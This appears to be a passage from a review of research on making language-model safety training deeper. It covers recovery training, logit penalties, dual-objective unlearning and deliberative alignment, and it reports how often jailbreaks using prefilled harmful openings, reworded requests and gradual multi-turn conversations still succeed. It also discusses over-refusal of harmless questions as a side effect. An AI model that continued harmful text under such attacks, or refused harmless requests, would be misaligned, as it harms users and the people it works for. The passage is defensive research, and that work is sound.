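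Bach and colleagues locate the unfinished learning by looking for base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. They counted about 45 of these in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones at early positions, and about 35 and 25 at later positions. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. They take this as a sign that safety training only partly changes a model's general style.

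This reading has problems. If the base model favours a token, chat training has made that token less probable, so this is poor evidence that training neglected it. Any two models with different probabilities will also have some such tokens, because each model's probabilities add up to one. The counts also compare the Llama 3.1 base model with a chat model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with safety training.

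Their interventions are more convincing. One lowers the logits of tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does, in proportion to the gap between the two models, as the response is generated. This exaggerates the effect of chat training on those tokens, much as steering attention heads exaggerates the difference between safety heads and continuation heads. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit intervention cut the success rate of short harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%.

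Running two models at once takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also trained the penalty into the model itself. The table gives success rates for longer harmful openings.

| Model | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama 2, the recovery training from Qi and colleagues did almost as well as the new method, at 0.8%. The new method's result therefore adds little support for the theory behind it, at least on the one model where the researchers compared the two. Qwen-2.5 still failed nearly half the time with the new method, so a method that almost solves the problem for one model may not for another.

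Before the training, 145 of Qwen-3's 384 replies included explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, and the reasoning typically came after the harmful content. After the training, 231 replies included such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe. The original model could evidently produce reasoning about safety partway through an answer without acting on it.

### Combining recovery with unlearning

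Recovery training teaches a model to leave a harmful answer but does little to make the answer itself less available. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, do both at once. For a harmful request *x*, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*, of which the model has already written the part *h*₍<k₎, their loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \; - \; \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

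The first term is recovery training, and the second is a form of unlearning. The second term falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

The dual-objective loss was designed to fix a weakness in DPO, which rewards only the change in the refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer's. At the start of DPO training, the push toward the refusal has a weight of one half. Once the refusal has become 100 times more probable relative to the harmful answer, the weight falls to 1/(1 + 100^β), or about 9% when β is 0.5. The same happens if the harmful answer has become 100 times less probable and the refusal is no more probable than before, so the model can learn to avoid the harmful answer without learning to refuse. In the dual-objective loss, the push toward the refusal doesn't depend on how improbable the harmful answer has become.

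A weighted version of the method puts more emphasis on the tokens that turn a reply toward refusal, such as "cannot". The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. All four trained versions learned from examples with partial harmful answers.

| Version | Harmful opening | Search attack | Attack over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| Recovery training alone | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
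| Dual objective | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| Dual objective, weighted | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

Recovery training accounts for most of the improvement on harmful openings, and unlearning adds a little. DPO did worse than plain recovery training even with the same kind of examples, which supports the criticism of DPO.

The last column matters more for implied requests. It covers attacks in which a conversation moves gradually from innocent topics toward harmful ones, so the reply doesn't start with harmful text. Recovery training had almost no effect on these attacks. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because their training data contained no long conversations. The model may also have failed to recognise these replies as harmful, in which case the ability to interrupt an answer wouldn't help.

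### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Deliberative alignment instead trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. A teacher model writes examples of this reasoning, and a student model learns from them. The training is much like the first stage of OpenAI's safe-completion training, and developers often add a round of reinforcement learning.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied this method with seven teacher models and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. The method made the students harder to jailbreak. The success rate of an automated attack that rewords requests fell from 88% to 68% against a small Llama model and from 68% to 18% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

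The students were still inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply drew a safe one more than half the time. The trained student also resembled the original student more on unsafe replies than on safe ones, both in next-token probabilities and in internal activity. They conclude that unsafe behaviour comes from the base model and survives the training.

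They then used this to choose between replies, picking from eight samples the one on which the trained model's activity least resembled the original's. On average across all combinations of teacher and student, this cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful prompts, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. Picking a sample at random made almost no difference.

This seems to support the idea that an old habit of continuing text persists under the safety training. That habit could come from learning to follow instructions as easily as from next-token training, because the "base" models here were students that had already been instruction-tuned. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same selection to ordinary instruction tuning, including comparisons with models that had only been through next-token training, success rates changed by −0.5% to 2.3%. They suggest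 that the inconsistency may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason. If so, it does little to explain why ordinary chat models finish harmful sentences.

### The cost in usefulness

A model that breaks off harmful answers easily might also break off harmless ones. The reported losses in general ability are mostly small. After Qi and colleagues' recovery training, a judge preferred Llama 2's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Bach and colleagues' models stayed within about 1.2 points of their original scores on five standard tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Llama-3-8B lost 1.3 points with recovery training and 0.4 with the weighted dual-objective method, but Gemma-2-2B lost between two and three points with each. Lyu and colleagues report no test of usefulness, so it is unknown how much usefulness, if any, their models lost in reaching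 very low success rates.

Deliberative alignment can have larger drawbacks. Choosing among eight replies lowered scores by an average of 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, and writing the eight replies took extra computation. The choice of teacher matters even more. Qwen 2.5 14B lost about half of its general ability when trained on the reasoning of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

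Over-refusal is the more obvious danger, and the evidence on it is poor. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that refusal training causes it because the harmful prompts in the training data also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to treat some of that wording as a reason to refuse. Recovery training could add to the problem, because the first few words of a harmful answer are often harmless, and a random cut may leave only those words before the refusal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues suspect that their models learned some false cues this way.

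Their measurements can't settle it. They report refusal rates on XSTest of 40.9% for the original Llama model, 39.6% after recovery training and 44.0% with the weighted method, and describe these as refusals of harmless questions. But 200 of the 450 XSTest prompts are unsafe, so a model that refused all of those and no others would have a refusal rate of 44.4%. The reported rates are so close to this that they may cover all the prompts, not just the harmless ones. The table also gives identical rates for Llama and Gemma under both of the new methods, which looks like a copying error.

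Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a broader comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, using three models to test supervised training, training on reasoning about safety, and a form of preference training. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, that didn't reduce the models' general ability, and that developers could correct with small edits. None of the methods met all three goals.

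### From harmful openings to unfinished sentences

None of these groups tested their methods on unfinished sentences, or on complete questions that only imply their harmful subject. They used requests that state the harm, often with harmful text already in the reply or with an attack added. The closest tests used reworded requests and gradual conversations. Lyu and colleagues' training with varied positions reduced the already low success rates of rewording attacks, from 7.5% to 1.0% for one and from 5.5% to 1.0% for another. The gains for Llama on gradual conversations were small.

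Recovery training may help with fragments because it teaches the model to refuse even where a refusal breaks the grammar, and it evidently works there. Kim and colleagues also trained the model on refusals that broke the grammar, but those refusals always came at the start of the reply, and the training mostly failed to carry over to new lead-ins. Recovery training would also teach the model to stop after it had written part of the missing ending, when the harm is easier to recognise.

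The existing examples include few interruptions early enough to stop a short completion, however. Qi and colleagues cut half of theirs at a random point in the first 100 tokens, so only about 6% of all the examples break off within the first 12. The first 12 tokens of a long set of instructions give away very little, but an unfinished sentence may need no more than that to complete, and those tokens could contain everything the fragment implied. If so, the model has to refuse before it writes any of them, because an interruption would come too late.
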